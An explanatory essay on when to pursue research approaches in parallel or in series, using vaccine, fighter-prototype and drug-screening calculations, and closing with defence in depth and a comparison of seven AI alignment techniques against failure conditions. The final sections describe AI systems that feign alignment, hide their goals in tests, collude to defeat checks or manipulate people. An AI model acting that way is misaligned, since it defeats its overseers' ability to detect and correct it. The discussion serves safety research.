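# Pursuing several plans in parallel on uncertain research problems

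## What does it mean to run several plans at once?

Pursuing several plans in parallel means working on two or more ways of solving a problem at the same time, before anyone knows which will work. Economists have studied the practice since the 1950s, when analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, looked at how the US Air Force developed new weapons. Organisations now face the same choice in their work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. A second approach may succeed if the first fails, but it takes money and attention, and the extra work may turn out to be unnecessary.

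Suppose a laboratory wants a vaccine against a new virus and sees three ways to make one. It could grow the virus and kill it with a chemical, so that it is harmless when injected. It could manufacture one protein from the virus's surface. Or it could inject genetic instructions that the body's cells use to make that protein. Each is an *approach*, a distinct way to tackle the problem that can succeed or fail on its own. Once the laboratory writes down the steps for one approach and the conditions each step depends on, it has a *plan*.

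Suppose each approach takes two years to prove or rule out. With a single plan, the director picks the killed virus, and if it fails the laboratory has no vaccine after two years. A more careful director adds a *contingency plan*, a fallback that the staff prepare in advance but use only if the main plan fails. They might sign a contract with a protein manufacturer and freeze the right cells so that a second attempt could begin quickly. Under a *series strategy*, the laboratory tries one approach at a time and starts the next only if the last one fails, whether or not it has prepared in advance. If only the third approach works, the vaccine arrives after six years. Under a *parallel strategy*, three teams start on the same day and the vaccine arrives after two years, but the laboratory pays for all three approaches even when the first would have been enough. Whether the saved time is worth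 the money depends on the odds, the costs and the deadline.

These terms come from research on how companies and governments manage development projects. In *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*, Abernathy and Rosenbloom (1969) studied actual projects and a computer simulation of the manager's decision. They counted a strategy as parallel only if the approaches were distinct and success with any one of them would complete the task. They called the alternative a sequential strategy, while the economist F. M. Scherer uses the word "series".

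Abernathy and Rosenbloom listed several benefits that a manager can get from a parallel strategy. One is better information. After six months of animal tests on all three vaccines, the director can choose based on results rather than a hunch. Another is *option value*, the value of being able to choose later, when more is known. The third is a *hedge*, effort spent so that the laboratory can still reach its goal if the favoured approach fails. A director who is certain to use the killed virus gets nothing from the information or the option, but she may still want the hedge. The opposite of option value is *lock-in*, where switching has become too costly even if another approach is better. A laboratory that builds a factory fit only for killed viruses is much closer to lock-in.

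Parallel approaches need to be distinct. Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, recalls that Richard Nelson already insisted in 1959 that parallel work is not duplication, because the designs differ. Having two teams follow the same recipe for a killed-virus vaccine protects the laboratory if one team's technique is poor, but not if the recipe is wrong. Even different recipes can have a *shared failure mode*, a condition under which several approaches fail together. The protein vaccine and the genetic vaccine both train the body to recognise the same surface protein, so a virus that changes that protein may defeat both. A director should therefore judge her *portfolio*, the set of approaches she supports, as a whole. An approach with mediocre odds can be worth more to her than one with better odds that would fail for the same reason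 as her favourite.

### Plans and hypotheses

Scientists had similar advice about explanations long before anyone gave it about projects. In *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses* (1890), the geologist T. C. Chamberlin argued that an investigator should consider every reasonable explanation and develop them all together, mainly because people grow fond of an explanation they think up, as a parent does of a child. They then collect the facts that fit it and overlook the rest without noticing. Chamberlin called an explanation held this way a ruling theory. The accepted remedy in his day was the working hypothesis, which a researcher holds only because it suggests what to look at next, but he thought it very easily became a ruling theory again. An investigator with several hypotheses has no single favourite to protect, and also has more tests to run, since each hypothesis suggests its own.

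Pursuing several plans differs from considering several hypotheses. Usually only one of several rival hypotheses can be true, so evidence for one counts against the others. But the killed virus and the protein may both make good vaccines, and a successful trial of the first doesn't lower the chances of the second. It may even raise them, by showing that the body can learn to fight this virus. Plans also take more work than hypotheses, which need only some mental discipline to keep in mind. Each plan needs its own labour, because it can't succeed unless someone works on it, whereas a hypothesis is true or false whatever anyone does.

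Chamberlin's best example weakens the contrast a little. Geologists of his time disagreed about what had made the basins of the Great Lakes. Some pointed to old river valleys whose outlets had become blocked, some to gouging by glaciers, and some to a downward bend in the earth's crust. Chamberlin thought all of them were partly right and the open problem was how much each cause had contributed, so his hypotheses were not exclusive either. But the three causes add up to one explanation, and a geologist who leaves one out gets it wrong, whereas the laboratory needs only one vaccine that works.

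Chamberlin's method offers only limited support for running projects in parallel. Elliott and Brook (2007), in *Revisiting Chamberlin*, suggest that even many of its proponents may not fully appreciate its historical basis. Chamberlin did recommend the method for practical affairs, but more for the inquiries that come before an enterprise than for carrying it out. He had in mind someone who has thought through what might happen and is ready to change course, which is closer to contingency planning than to pursuing several plans at once. He also warned that someone who holds steadily to a poorer policy may do better than someone who wavers between two good ones. This warning applies much more to one researcher who splits her week among three projects than to a laboratory with a separate team on each, because the laboratory doesn't have to switch between them.

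### Trying other plans before the first one fails

*Essaying Other Plans*, a March 2024 post by Screwtape on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and decisions, argues for actually doing the work in parallel, at the scale of one person's projects. "Essay" has its older sense here, "to try". Screwtape used to make one plan, perhaps with fallbacks, and try something else if it failed. The line "we are not limited to a single plan", from the fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, changed this.

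In the procedure Screwtape describes, the planner writes down the goal and the steps that lead to it, and looks for the points where the plan could go wrong. The planner then starts a fresh page and writes a second set of steps that shares nothing with the first except the result. Someone who wants to learn the guitar might follow videos under one plan and find a local teacher under the other. The next step is to compare the plans and look for conflicts. Plans usually compete for the planner's own time, and collaborators can only partly relieve this because they are scarce too. Plans can also help each other. Screwtape wanted more people to answer a community survey, and writing more posts on the forum both reached readers directly and made other people more willing to spread the word.

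Plans with long waiting times are the easiest to combine. For example, a person looking for an event room can write to every venue on the same day and wait for all the replies at once. Once some plans are doing better than others, Screwtape advises moving effort towards them and giving up on the rest openly and without guilt. If people could never abandon a plan, only very safe plans would be worth starting.

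Screwtape's other main warning is against stopping at the first passable plan. Someone who wants a high number and may roll a die as often as he likes has no reason to stop at a four. The comparison fits thinking up plans, which takes minutes, much better than carrying them out, because a roll takes no effort and shows its result at once, while a line of research may take years to show anything. Most of the examples in the post are also quick and easy to try, and the post is a personal account with no data on how often the habit helps. One reader, who wanted to become a film director, commented that inventing a dozen plans is easy if the only goal is to have a dozen, but painful if all of them must be equally good. Screwtape responded by listing every idea that came to him in a few minutes, including a film projected onto a screen held up by drones, and only then looking for the ones worth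 keeping. If a single good idea survives, he works on that one, so the advice to pursue several plans at once applies only to people who have at least two worth their effort.

The clearest example comes from another commenter, who had to finish a study on human participants by the end of the summer and had two ways to recruit them. One was more impressive but much less likely to work; the other was easier. The commenter spent a few weeks on the impressive method, sent over 30 emails without success, then switched to the easier method and found participants. This felt like good judgement at the time, but after reading the post, the commenter saw that both methods could have run together from the start. Participants were scarce, and there was time to spare for the extra work. Trying the methods in series did succeed, but the commenter lost some weeks and probably some participants. Running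 both at once would also have had a drawback, since the two groups would have gone through slightly different versions of the study.

Screwtape gives a further reason, based on his own temperament. When a plan stalls, moving to another plan for the same goal keeps up his momentum, and having others under way makes it less stressful to think about one of them failing. He does not know how typical this is. But his experience fits well with Chamberlin's worry about affection, since a person with other plans can more easily admit that a favourite is going badly.

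### When nobody knows the odds

If researchers knew how likely each plan was to work, they could calculate how many to run. Economists call a situation *risk* when the possible outcomes and their probabilities are known, as when a gambler rolls a fair die. Under *deep uncertainty*, people don't know or don't agree on the probabilities, or even the list of possible outcomes. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* also uses the term when people cannot agree on a model of how the system works, or on how much the different outcomes matter.

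Research often involves deep uncertainty. A new approach has no track record, experts often disagree about its chances, and some of the obstacles are ones nobody has thought of yet. Lenfle, who studies the American project that built the atomic bomb, quotes the physicist Henry Smyth's account of how physicists of equally high ability often made conflicting predictions in 1940. A year later the project had seven candidate methods for separating the kind of uranium it needed, and it ended up using three. No list of risks could have settled the choice because, as Lenfle puts it, such a team faces events that it doesn't know about and can't prepare for. The team can still back approaches that have little in common.

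Not all research is this uncertain. A company that has run hundreds of similar drug trials can count its successes and treat the next trial almost as a bet with known odds. Most research falls somewhere in between, where even rough numbers are useful because they show how much a plan relies on assumptions.

Take the protein vaccine. For the plan to work, the protein must provoke an immune response, cells must produce it in quantity, it must survive storage, and it must protect people in a trial. This is a *conjunctive plan*, one that works only if every one of its conditions holds. Suppose that each condition has an 80% chance, given that the earlier ones have held. The chance for the whole plan is then

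0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

so a plan in which every step looks fairly safe is more likely to fail than to succeed.

People tend to overestimate the chance that a series of events will all happen, and to underestimate the chance that at least one of them will. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, report an experiment by Bar-Hillel in which subjects chose between bets on drawing marbles from a bag. Most preferred betting on seven reds in a row from a bag that was 90% red (a 48% chance) to betting on one red from a bag that was half red (50%). Most also preferred the half-red bag to a bet on at least one red in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red (52%). Choosing the worse bet lowered a subject's chance of winning by only about two percentage points, but Tversky and Kahneman cite other studies that point the same way. Their explanation is that people start from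 the chance of a single draw and adjust too little. Someone who plans like this will put too much trust in one long chain of steps and underestimate the chance that at least one of several long shots succeeds.

### Who is choosing

The vaccine director can hire three teams, but a researcher working alone is limited by her own hours, as Screwtape was. She can easily work on a second plan while the first one is waiting on something, but when both need her full attention, time spent on one delays the other. An organisation has more room, because different people can give each approach their whole week, but it must find the money and somebody must decide when to stop paying. Abernathy and Rosenbloom wrote about parallel plans at the level of the organisation.

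A research field can cover all three vaccines even if each laboratory pursues only one, provided the laboratories choose different ones. But a field usually has nobody in charge, and if each laboratory sensibly picks the approach that looks best, they may all pick the same one. Chamberlin saw a different problem with relying on the field for variety. The geologists who argued over the Great Lakes covered the main causes between them, each with good facts on his side, but he doubted that anyone who held only one hypothesis would work out how much each cause had contributed. Vaccine teams have less need of that judgement, because a trial can show that one vaccine works whatever the other teams believe.

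## When does trying several approaches at once beat trying them in turn?

Suppose each of the laboratory's three vaccines has a 40% chance of working, and the failure of one would not change the chances of the others. All three fail with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, so the laboratory gets at least one vaccine with probability 0.784. In general, if each of n independent approaches succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

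1 − (1 − p)^n

The second vaccine adds 24 percentage points to the first one's 40% chance of success, the third adds about 14, and a fourth would add fewer than 9. The gains shrink because an extra approach matters only if all the others fail. They shrink much more slowly when each approach is unlikely to succeed. If each has a 5% chance, the second adds 4.75 points to the first one's 5, and it takes about 60 approaches to reach a 95% chance that at least one succeeds.

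Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, used this formula to work out how many approaches to fund. If success is worth B and every approach costs M, the nth approach is worth adding as long as

p × (1 − p)^(n−1) × B > M

Suppose each approach costs $1 million and has a 20% chance of success, and success is worth $20 million. The seventh approach adds about $1.05 million of expected benefit and the eighth only $0.84 million, so the laboratory should stop at seven. Doubling the value of success to $40 million would raise that number only to ten.

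The formula assumes that one success is enough and that the approaches fail independently. If they can fail for the same reason, the real chance of at least one success is lower.

Ten independent approaches with a 20% chance each give an 89% chance of at least one success, whether the laboratory runs them together or in turn. If it runs them together, it pays for all ten and waits one period, the time one approach takes. If it runs them in turn and stops at the first success, it pays for about 4.5 approaches on average and waits about 4.5 periods. Running them together is therefore better only if a period of delay costs more than about 1.6 times as much as an approach.

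Parallel work helps much less when delay does no harm. Dughmi, Kalayci and colleagues (2026), in *Batched Pandora's Box*, studied a problem in which someone pays to open boxes with unknown prizes and keeps the best prize. Anyone who plans to open five boxes at once could instead open the same five one by one and ignore the prizes until the end. Looking at the prizes along the way can only help, so opening boxes one at a time is never worse unless each round has its own cost.

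### Nelson's fighter aircraft

Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, argued that the US Air Force had most reason to run projects in parallel when it wanted a large technical advance, did not know which design was best, and could build prototypes cheaply compared with the whole system. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, goes through the example from Nelson's 1961 article on the same subject.

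The Air Force wants a new fighter. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. With probability 0.4 the tests show that the design is good, and finishing it takes another $50 million and 20 months. With probability 0.6 the design is poor, and finishing it takes another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force gets its fighter either way, so it risks only delay and extra cost. If it builds several prototypes, it finishes a good one when there is one and otherwise finishes a poor one chosen at random.

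With one prototype, the expected cost and time are

10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = $90 million

20 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 50 = 58 months

With two prototypes, the chance that both are poor is 0.36, and the figures become

20 + 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 100 = $88 million

20 + 0.64 × 20 + 0.36 × 50 = 50.8 months

The second prototype saves time and lowers the expected cost of the project. It costs $10 million, but it reduces the chance of having to finish a poor design by 24 percentage points. Finishing a poor design costs an extra $50 million, so this reduction saves $12 million on average. If prototypes cost $15 million each, the second would still save seven months but would add $3 million to the expected cost.

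A third prototype lowers the chance of being left with a poor design by another 14.4 percentage points, which saves $7.2 million and 4.3 months. Because the prototype itself costs $10 million, the total cost rises to $90.8 million, while the time falls to 46.5 months. A fourth saves only $4.3 million and 2.6 months, bringing the totals to $96.5 million and 43.9 months.

Nelson assumed that the Air Force would pay $1 million to finish a month earlier. At that price, the third prototype's savings are worth $11.5 million, which is more than it costs, but the fourth's are worth $6.9 million, which is less than it costs, so three is the best number. The exact figure for delay doesn't matter much, because three remains best for any delay cost between about $0.65 million and $2.2 million a month. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson also advised an organisation in a hurry to run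 more projects and spend faster on each.

### Building the prototypes in turn

Scherer objected that Nelson had compared parallel prototypes only with a single prototype that the Air Force must finish however badly it turns out. Nelson had left out series strategies. The Air Force could build one prototype, drop it if it is poor, and build a different one. Suppose it does this up to three times and finishes the third whatever the tests show. It always builds the first prototype, builds the second with probability 0.6 and the third with probability 0.36, so it builds 1.96 on average. The expected cost and time are

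1.96 × 10 + 0.784 × 50 + 0.216 × 100 = $80.4 million

1.96 × 20 + 0.784 × 20 + 0.216 × 50 = 65.7 months

This is cheaper than any of Nelson's parallel strategies, but slower. Compared with three prototypes in parallel, it saves $10.4 million and takes 19.2 months longer. Three in parallel are therefore the better choice if a month of delay costs more than about $0.54 million (10.4 ÷ 19.2). At Nelson's figure of $1 million a month, they come out almost $9 million ahead, so his advice still holds despite the objection if delay really costs the Air Force that much.

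Scherer's calculation leaves out the cost of keeping a project open. In the early 1960s General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's ballistic missile programme, told a meeting that the quickest way to develop something was also the cheapest. Scherer thought he meant overheads, the salaries and facilities that an organisation pays for every month until the work is done. If the fighter project had overheads of more than $0.54 million a month, developing three prototypes in parallel would be cheaper than developing them in series, even if the Air Force didn't mind waiting.

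The Air Force could also combine the two strategies by building two prototypes together, and another two only if both of the first pair are poor. On Nelson's figures, this costs $83.7 million and takes 51.1 months on average. It is nearly as fast as building two and settling for the better one, and it costs $4.3 million less.

| Strategy | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected time (months) | Total if a month's delay costs $1 million |
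|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| Two in parallel | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| Three in parallel | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| Four in parallel | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| Up to three in series | 80.4 | 65.7 | 146.1 |
| Two, then two more if both are poor | 83.7 | 51.1 | 134.8 |

### How much to do at once

Scherer found a similar advantage for mixed schedules when the odds were much worse, as in the early search for drug molecules, where each trial might have a 1% chance of success. In one case he calculated, each trial costs $1,000 and takes a year, and a success brings in $25,000 a year until year 25. If the laboratory must run all its trials in the first year, the most profitable number is 108, which gives a 66% chance of success. If it can spread them over two years, it should run 87 in the first year and another 87 only if those all fail. This raises the chance of success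 to 83% and lengthens the project by only about five months on average.

The second year adds a lot of profit even though Scherer assumed that nobody learns from the failures. The laboratory can afford to plan more trials because it may never have to pay for the later ones. A third and fourth year add little more. In his 1966 paper Scherer also found that profit depended much more on running the right number of approaches each year than on how many years the plan covered. So a director who can't see far ahead can choose a sensible number for this year and reconsider next year.

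The right number of approaches to run at once depends heavily on what success is worth. Scherer also criticized Nelson for treating delay as a set monthly charge, when the real loss is the benefits people would have had in the meantime. The larger those benefits, the more approaches a project should run at once. Scherer observes that small university projects usually try approaches one after another, while important problems tend to have many investigators working on them at the same time. His best-known example of parallel work is the atomic bomb project.

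A lower chance of success also favours trying more approaches, but only up to a point. Scherer found no profitable schedule when each trial had a 1% chance of success and success was worth $7,500 a year or less. When the odds are low, success must be worth a lot to justify even one attempt, but once it is, making many attempts is usually worthwhile.

Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke (1999), in *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives*, worked out a formula for the number of rounds in a slightly different problem. A designer knows that one of N candidates is the best and can recognise it by testing it. Each test costs c and each round of waiting costs d. The best number of rounds is

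1/2 + √(1/4 + 2cN/d)

rounded down, but never fewer than one or more than N. Suppose there are 100 equally likely candidates, a test costs $1,000, and a round of waiting costs $20,000. The formula gives three rounds, with about 53 candidates in the first, 34 in the second and 13 in the third. The average bill is about $103,000. Testing everything at once would cost $120,000, and testing one candidate at a time would cost over a million, nearly all of it for waiting.

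Expensive tests favour testing approaches in turn, and slow tests favour testing them in parallel. Loch and colleagues describe how new chemical methods made drug tests so cheap that companies went from testing five or ten compounds in a round to hundreds or thousands. Car makers, by contrast, gained computer simulations that return results almost immediately, so their engineers could run one test after another and use each result to plan the next.

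A round may also have a fixed cost, such as the cost of setting up a clinical trial, regardless of how many approaches it includes. Dughmi and colleagues show that a director then can't just rank her approaches individually and start with the best. In their example, a round costs 10 to set up, plus 1 for each approach. One approach has a 10% chance of paying 100 and otherwise pays nothing. Another always pays 9. Run alone, the risky approach loses 1 on average and the safe one loses 2. Run together, they return 18.1 on average and cost 12, because they share the set-up cost and the director can fall back on the safe result if the risky approach fails.

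Dughmi and colleagues add a third approach that costs 91 and always pays 100. When the director scores each approach separately, this one ranks between the other two. If she can run only two at a time and always pairs neighbours in the ranking, she never runs the other two together, which is the pair that makes money. Dughmi and colleagues also prove that finding the best batches can be computationally intractable, even when the director knows all the odds.

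### Learning from failures

The fighter example also leaves out what the engineers might learn from a bad prototype. Suppose the killed-virus vaccine fails, but researchers learn from the trial which immune response a vaccine must produce, and this raises the protein vaccine's chance from 40% to 60%. Trying the two in turn then succeeds with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.76. Trying two in parallel succeeds with probability 0.64, and adding a third raises that only to 0.784. So when researchers can learn from a failure, choosing between working in turn and in parallel affects the chance of success as well as the cost.

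Scherer agreed that learning strengthens the case for trying approaches in turn, though only a laboratory that can wait gets the benefit. Parallel teams, however, can exchange ideas, share equipment that none could afford alone, or work harder because they are competing. In 1966 he thought ideas probably pass more usefully from one attempt to the next than between simultaneous attempts, but he admitted there was little evidence either way.

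It is unclear whether unreliable tests favor parallel work. In their working paper, Loch and colleagues concluded that unreliable tests make it more attractive. Each result rules out less, so the designer needs more rounds, and every round takes time. In the abstract of the published version of *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives*, they concluded that unreliable tests make parallel work less attractive. The effect may well depend on details of the model, so noisy tests don't give a manager a good reason to choose either strategy.

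### When some successes are worth far more than others

All of these calculations except the one with the boxes treat one success as the end of the search, but some successes are much more valuable than others. Scherer cites samples of innovations in which the most profitable tenth earned between 48% and 93% of the profits. He used a simulated dartboard to see how many projects are worth funding when profits are this uneven.

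The board has 100 cells, each with a payoff that the computer draws at random from a very skewed distribution, so most cells are worth little and a few are worth a lot. Funding a project means throwing a dart that lands on a random cell. A second hit on the same cell earns nothing, as when a company launches a product almost identical to one already on sale. Scherer made 40 such boards, whose richest cells were worth from about $58,000 to over $1 million. He tried between 5 and 100 throws, all made at once, at costs of up to $12,000 per throw.

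When a throw cost $4,000 or less, 100 throws, the largest number he tried, earned the most. The best number was 50 at $6,000 a throw and 20 at $8,000. Someone with perfect aim would have thrown only about 29 darts at $4,000 each, one for every cell worth more than that. Not knowing where the valuable cells were therefore made it worth funding many more projects when they were cheap, but made much less difference when they were expensive.

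The exact numbers are uncertain. At $6,000 a throw, profits also had a smaller peak at 20 throws, which Scherer attributed to luck. Luck mattered so much partly because even many throws can miss the richest cell. The chance of hitting it at least once is 1 − 0.99^n, or 18% with 20 throws, about 40% with 50 and 63% with 100. A few lucky hits on very rich cells can greatly change the average of 40 boards. Scherer was confident only that the best number of throws lies between 15 and 40 when the project is close to breaking even.

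He did not simulate throwing the darts in rounds, so the experiment can't show whether parallel throws beat series ones. But skewed payoffs do weaken one advantage of working in series. Much of the saving comes from stopping at the first success, which on a board like this is usually mediocre. A laboratory that wants the best result has to keep going for longer and loses part of that saving.

### Working to a deadline

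A hard deadline limits how many approaches the laboratory can try in series. If the vaccine must be ready in two years, the laboratory has time for only one, which gives it a 40% chance of success, compared with 78% for trying all three in parallel. With four years it can try two in turn, for a 64% chance. With six years it can try all three, and the parallel strategy no longer has better odds. If each approach has probability p of success, a laboratory that runs k approaches at a time for r rounds succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^(kr), so it can make up for having fewer rounds by running more approaches in each.

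Average times can hide this effect. The table below gives the chance that each strategy for the fighter finishes by a given month, assuming Nelson's durations are exact.

| Strategy | By month 40 | By month 60 | By month 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Three in parallel | 78% | 78% | 100% |
| Up to three in series | 40% | 64% | 64% |
| Two, then two more if both are poor | 64% | 87% | 87% |

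The series strategy takes 65.7 months on average but misses a 70-month deadline more than a third of the time. Even a single prototype always meets that deadline, because the Air Force finishes it whether or not it is good. Two pairs of prototypes are the best choice for a 60-month deadline but not for a 70-month one. With a 70-month deadline, the Air Force does better to finish a poor design at once than to start looking for a good one. A 40-month deadline leaves no time for a second round, so only the number of prototypes in the first round matters.

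If the laboratory has time for several rounds, it can save money by leaving more of the work until the later ones. Scherer found that the cheapest way to spread 60 approaches, each with a 5% chance of success, over six periods was to run 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and then 17. The laboratory always pays for the early approaches but pays for the later ones only if everything before them has failed. Loch and colleagues recommend shrinking rounds instead, because they count a cost for every round of waiting, whereas Scherer's schedule assumes that only the final date matters. When he fixed the average finishing time instead, he too found that slightly shrinking rounds were better. The savings from the growing schedule are small, as it costs only 3.3% less than running ten approaches in every period.

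Lee and Li, in *Sequential Search with Adaptive Intensity*, studied a searcher who can choose how hard to search in each period and keeps the best result found so far. Earlier economists had found that, without a deadline, the searcher should search equally hard in every period until she finds something good enough. With a deadline, trying options strictly one at a time is generally not the best plan. Lee and Li show that a searcher whose best result hasn't improved should search harder as the deadline approaches, since she has fewer chances left. A good result is a reason to search less hard, because further searching is less likely to improve on it.

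The two effects also interact, since a good result reduces the effort worth making by more when the deadline is near. A junior researcher on probation, one of Lee and Li's examples, should therefore take on more projects at once towards the end if the early ones have failed, but has much less reason to do so if one of them has gone well. Both Scherer's model and theirs assume that every attempt finishes on time. Real research often overruns, so a researcher who leaves most of her attempts to the last period may get a good result too late.

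## How much protection is left when the plans can fail for the same reason?

Suppose the laboratory now has four vaccines in development that all target the same surface protein, so none will work if the virus changes it. The researchers think there is a 60% chance that the protein stays the same, and if it does, each vaccine has a 30% chance of working. Each vaccine therefore has an 18% chance overall (0.6 × 0.3). The chance that at least one works is

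0.6 × (1 − 0.7^4) ≈ 0.456

or about 46%. Four independent approaches with the same 18% chance each would reach about 55%. The gap widens as the laboratory adds vaccines. Ten give 58% if they share the assumption and 86% if they are independent. However many the laboratory adds, the first figure can never pass 60%, because all of them fail if the protein changes.

If the director has money for a fifth approach, she could add another vaccine of the same kind, which would raise the overall chance of success to 49.9%. Or she could back a vaccine that targets a different part of the virus. That vaccine has only a 10% chance of working, little more than half that of another vaccine of the same kind, but adding it would raise the overall chance to 51.0%.

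A fifth vaccine matters only if the other four fail, in which case the protein has probably changed. Four failures lower the chance that it stayed the same from 60% to about 26%, so a fifth vaccine of the same kind would have about an 8% chance of working. The different vaccine would still have a 10% chance. A vaccine that could work only if the protein changed would be even better. If it had a 25% chance in that case, its overall chance would also be 10%, but it would raise the chance that at least one vaccine works to 55.6%, because it could succeed only when the other four were bound to fail.

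A shared assumption does little harm if it is very likely to be true. If the researchers were 95% sure of the protein, the chance that at least one of the four vaccines works would be 72%, compared with 74% for four independent vaccines with the same individual odds. Adding another vaccine of the same kind would then help more than adding the different one, raising the chance to 79% instead of 75%. The director therefore needs to know both which approaches depend on the shared assumption and how likely it is to be true.

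### Alternatives and layers

The vaccines are alternatives, and the laboratory needs only one of them. In a related idea called *defence in depth*, engineers build several protections into one system so that some still work if others fail. A nuclear power station, for example, has monitoring and emergency plans as well as reliable equipment. Safety researchers often picture the protections as slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only if the holes in all the slices line up.

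Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much defence in depth relies on independence. If ten protections each have a 10% chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they all fail under exactly the same conditions, the chance is still 10%, the same as with one protection. Even a small overlap removes most of the benefit. If some condition with a 1% chance of occurring defeats all ten, the chance of total failure is at least 1%, and a single protection with a 1% failure rate would do at least as well.

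Layers and alternatives differ in two practical ways. Layers have to work together in the same system, while alternatives, such as a protein vaccine and a killed-virus vaccine, don't have to be compatible. Alternatives also help only if someone can tell which one has succeeded. A vaccine trial can usually settle that, but an AI system might behave well in every test either because its developers have aligned it or because it has learned to hide its goals.

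The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends defence in depth for general-purpose AI, including controls outside the model, such as limits on the materials needed for an attack. It also warns that this method is unlikely to be enough on its own, because it focuses on preventing accidents. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) criticises the Swiss cheese model for treating failures as random when they depend on how the whole system is built, and argues that it is better to remove the hazard by design. This objection is strong against multiplying the layers' failure rates together, but weaker against Dung and Mai, who ask where the layers would fail together.

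### Seven alignment techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques with seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train language models:

- In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely.
- *Reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF) replaces some or all of those people with an AI model that follows written principles.
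- In *weak-to-strong generalisation*, a weaker supervisor labels examples for a more capable model, in the hope that the model will end up better than its supervisor.

The other four are more varied:

- In *debate*, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, and training rewards the winner.
- In *representation engineering*, researchers find the activity inside a model that goes with a concept such as honesty, and then strengthen or suppress it.
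- *Scientist AI* is a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals.
- In *iterated amplification*, a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems, and the combined result is used to train a stronger system.

The first of the seven conditions is that developers won't or can't accept the *safety tax*, which is what they give up to make a system safe, often some performance. The second is that AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps. The third is *deceptive alignment* early in training, when a system only pretends to share its developers' goals. The fourth is that AI systems collude to defeat the technique. The fifth is *emergent misalignment*, in which narrow training, for example on insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many unrelated areas. The sixth is that judging an answer is not much easier than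 producing one. The seventh is that a model behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations.

In the table below, "Yes" means that the condition could make the technique fail. "No" means only that the condition poses no special threat to the technique, not that the technique works.

| Technique | Safety tax | Extreme or sudden progress | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard to judge answers | Dangerous generalisation |
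|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLAIF | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear (text: yes) | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No (text: yes) | No (text: yes) | No | No | Yes |

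Dung and Mai filled in the cells by reasoning from published research, without running experiments. They judged RLHF affordable because it also makes products more useful, and RLAIF affordable for much the same reason. Weak-to-strong training uses ordinary methods, and representation engineering is cheap. Scientist AI would probably be less capable than its competitors for the foreseeable future, and iterated amplification needs a person to split up every task. Debate takes many rounds and a human judge, but it might become affordable if AI judges could replace people or if a little debate training were enough.

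Very capable AI is a problem for RLHF because people can't reward true answers if they can't tell which ones are true. RLAIF and weak-to-strong training could fail if a new system were too far ahead of the last one for the older system to supervise it. Debate has a similar limit, since a human judge may eventually be unable to follow the argument. Representation engineering acts on the model's internal workings, so Dung and Mai expect it to work however capable the model is. They also see no special danger for iterated amplification, because people control which skills the system learns. Scientist AI might develop goals of its own as it became more capable, or manipulate people even without them.

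A deceptive system could behave well during RLHF, RLAIF or weak-to-strong training to avoid being changed. It might also evade representation engineering, which researchers apply only after the system has acquired its abilities. In a debate, the opponent could expose the deception, and mathematical results show that honest strategies can win under idealised assumptions. Scientist AI is safe from this problem if it really has no goals. Collusion threatens techniques in which AI systems check or train one another, but not RLHF or representation engineering. Collusion might also affect Scientist AI if developers use it to guard another system.

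Researchers have already found emergent misalignment in models trained with RLHF, and Dung and Mai see no reason why RLAIF, weak-to-strong training or debate would prevent it. Representation engineering might prevent it, because the problem seems to come from internal features that researchers can locate. Scientist AI and iterated amplification would skip the usual first stage of training, where Dung and Mai think the problem begins. RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong training and debate are also the ones that fail if answers are hard to judge, because they rely on feedback or a judge. Only Scientist AI avoids the last condition, because it does not rely on alignment training.

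RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training are the techniques that developers can most easily add to their current methods, but they share five of the seven weaknesses. RLAIF and weak-to-strong training also share a sixth, collusion. A company that uses all three therefore gets much less protection than it would from three techniques with different weaknesses. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique with different weaknesses to a more reliable one with the usual weaknesses, as the director did when she chose the vaccine with a 10% chance of working.

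Dung and Mai's text and table disagree in several places. They mark sudden or extreme progress as unclear for Scientist AI in the table, but call it a failure mode in the text. In the table they mark iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both. They also write that Scientist AI and iterated amplification have the fewest failure modes, but if the text is right about deception and collusion, iterated amplification has four, twice as many as representation engineering. Their discussion also omits dangerous generalisation from the weaknesses of representation engineering, although both the table and the earlier analysis include it. These discrepancies don't change the finding about the three cheap techniques, but they weaken the case for iterated amplification.

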